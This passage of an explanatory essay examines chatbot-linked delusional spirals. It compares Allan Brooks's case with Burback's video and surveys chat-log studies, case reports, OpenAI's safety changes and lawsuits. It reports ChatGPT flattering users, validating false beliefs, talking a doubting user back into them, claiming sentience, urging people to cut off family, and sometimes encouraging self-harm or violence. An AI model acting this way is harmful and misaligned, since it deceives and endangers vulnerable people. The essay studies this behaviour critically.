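Adler then ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label messages, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, they labeled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about Brooks's uniqueness. Milton's conclusion that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral goes a little too far. Ordinary chats might also score high for flattery, and without figures for those it is hard to know whether the classifiers would have distinguished Brooks's conversation from them.

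### Brooks and Burback compared

Burback brought ChatGPT a fully formed delusion, whereas Brooks started with a question about pi. ChatGPT did much to turn that question into a theory, suggesting uses for it and making it seem more important. The video is therefore a fair test of how ChatGPT handles a false belief somebody already holds, but not of how ordinary curiosity can turn into one.

ChatGPT's flattery is the part of the video that most closely resembles what happened to real users. By Miller's count, Burback got ChatGPT to agree with him in two messages. Brooks got "Brilliant question" straight away and grander praise a little later. Burback's claim was much sillier than anything Brooks said at the start, so the video probably doesn't exaggerate how easily ChatGPT gave praise.

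ChatGPT's advice about family was harsher in the video, where it told Burback to cut off contact. When Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT sympathised with Brooks, explained why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur and offered to write a simpler version of the theory for his brother. This may have been more effective than telling Brooks to cut off contact, which could have put him on his guard. Other users apparently got advice closer to Burback's. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) mentions reports of chatbots advising people to see less of their family and friends, or to stop taking medication.

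Both men did what ChatGPT told them. ChatGPT's instructions to Brooks made more sense, because someone who had really broken the world's encryption should warn the authorities. But real cases can be as odd as Burback's trip to the desert. Milton also describes Tom Millar, a former correctional officer in Ontario, who applied to be pope after ChatGPT praised him as a visionary physicist.

The biggest difference is that Brooks believed what ChatGPT told him. He had doubts throughout, and ChatGPT kept talking him out of them. Nothing written about the video describes Burback pleading for an honest opinion as Brooks did, so the video may leave out the worst of what ChatGPT did to Brooks. His case also weakens the excuse that ChatGPT was only playing along, because he asked whether it was role-playing and it said it wasn't.

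### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, from March 2026, covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some people volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group where Brooks now works. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusional spirals are.

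The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. The logs held far too many messages to label by hand, so a Gemini model read each message, along with the three before it, and scored it from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes about harm required a 9. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, the model agreed with their majority view 77.9% of the time.

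Two researchers also checked every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked as violent. So the model can overcount badly on some codes, and nobody checked the other codes as thoroughly.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs and were sycophantic in more than 70%, though the paper's introduction puts sycophancy above 80%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. They discouraged violent thoughts in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for encouraging violence, 17% and 33.3%, and its online summary repeats the higher one.

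These logs make parts of Burback's story, such as the episode with the rock, more believable. Nine of the 19 users had pseudoscientific theories, three felt that someone was watching them, and six performed rituals. But all 19 also treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed love or friendship for it, and accounts of the video show little sign of that. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, though this may be because people who were already attached to the chatbot talked for longer.

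One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone who starts by pretending, as Burback did, may not stay detached.

### What a psychiatric history adds

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had both chat logs and medical records, which are rarely available together, for "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

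ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication.

Her outpatient psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. The delusions came back three months after her first stay, following another stretch of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say this second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

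Ms. A was a professional with no history of psychosis, but her records also show a mood disorder, stimulant use, lost sleep and a self-described tendency towards magical thinking, any of which might have contributed. A newspaper could have left these out and still described her truthfully. News descriptions of Brooks call for the same caution. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness, but he was sleeping badly and, late in the episode, smoking a lot of cannabis. Neither seems to explain how the episode started, because by Milton's account both began after ChatGPT had started praising the theory.

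### Do chatbots cause delusions?

The dispute over the term "AI psychosis" is partly about cause. The chat-log researchers prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The psychiatry researcher Hudon keeps "AI psychosis" for the ways chatbots might trigger, amplify or reshape psychotic experiences in vulnerable people. In *AI Psychosis?*, Halassa worries that alarming news coverage affects how people interpret their distress, and that some may unconsciously take on the role of "AI victim". Such coverage could well distort what people remember, but it can't explain Brooks's messages, which he wrote before it surged in the summer of 2025.

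The best evidence that chatbots can start delusions comes from people with no earlier illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of them. Of all 185 reports, 32.4% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, 5.9% mentioned a psychotic disorder, and 44.9% seemed to describe a first mental illness.

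The 32.4% who mentioned a diagnosis is probably too low a figure, because the form for relatives, friends and partners had no question about diagnoses. Of that group, 8.9% mentioned one, compared with 54.7% of people writing about themselves. The clinicians also agreed poorly on which reports described a first illness. Nobody verified the reports, and the people who sent them had chosen to report harm.

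There is a good case for the opposite view, that chatbots mainly give people who are already ill a new subject for their delusions. People have worked new technology into their delusions for at least a century, including radio, television and satellites, none of which could reply to them or flatter them. Ms. A's second episode fits this view. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says that AI can spark the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make somebody prone to delusions.

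People who are already becoming ill might also turn to chatbots, perhaps because they are lonely or can't sleep. This must happen sometimes, but it doesn't explain every case. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for emails and recipes. In the reports that gave durations, the median was 12 months for chatbot use and 4 months for symptoms. Those medians come from different groups of reports, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests many people were using chatbots well before they fell ill.

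A third possibility is that chatbots strengthen delusions regardless of who starts them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on logs from 19 users, collected in the same research programme as the chat-log study. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. A version in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

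Users strongly affected the chatbot's next replies, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users started out weaker but became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest effect on average was the chatbot's influence on itself. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. This may partly explain why a new chat helped Brooks, since Gemini had no earlier claims of its own to stay consistent with.

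This evidence is about timing and can't establish cause. Something outside the conversation, such as a week of bad sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional, and the change could show up in the model as the chatbot's influence. An experiment would be better, but deliberately deluding people would be unethical.

In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues proposed an "amplification spiral" to explain how the strengthening might work. In it, the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, makes up content that fits the user's personal history, and approves of the result without testing it against reality. As an example, they describe a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. It praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

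The spiral could worsen an existing illness or start a new one. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis, and they didn't search the literature systematically. It is also unclear whether all three habits are necessary. Researchers could test that by changing one habit at a time in simulated conversations, though this would only measure the chatbot's side of the conversation.

Chatbots probably help to keep some delusions going, and there is better evidence for this than for the claim that they start delusions in healthy people. But much of the evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for chatbot harm. It supplied Morrin's reports and many of the chat logs, and its chief executive co-authored Morrin's study. People who join such a group are likely to be those who blame the chatbot.

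### What has changed since the video

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published a week before Boing Boing posted about Burback, estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that small differences in measurement could change these figures a lot. For example, if the true share of users were 0.03%, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.04% of unaffected users would produce a figure of 0.07%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

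OpenAI had already changed the default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Automatic graders judged 92% of the new version's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August. Clinicians found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new version. Either version of GPT-5 could be the newer model that Miller said had suggested psychological services.

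The company also added break reminders and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This partly solved the problem of users going back to GPT-4o, and OpenAI solved it fully by removing that model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A later safeguard, "safety summaries", is meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. But OpenAI says the summaries currently focus on self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have detected the risk to a man who thought he had broken the world's encryption.

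In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including one for Brooks. He alleges that the company and Sam Altman designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and rushed GPT-4o to market without enough testing. He is seeking damages, warning labels, an independent monitor and automatic alerts to users' emergency contacts. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that he had invented faster-than-light travel, according to *Fatal deception*. OpenAI called Brooks's experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and had not filed a defence by March 2026.

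Newer models behave better, though unevenly. In the August 2026 replay test by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored about 70%. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.
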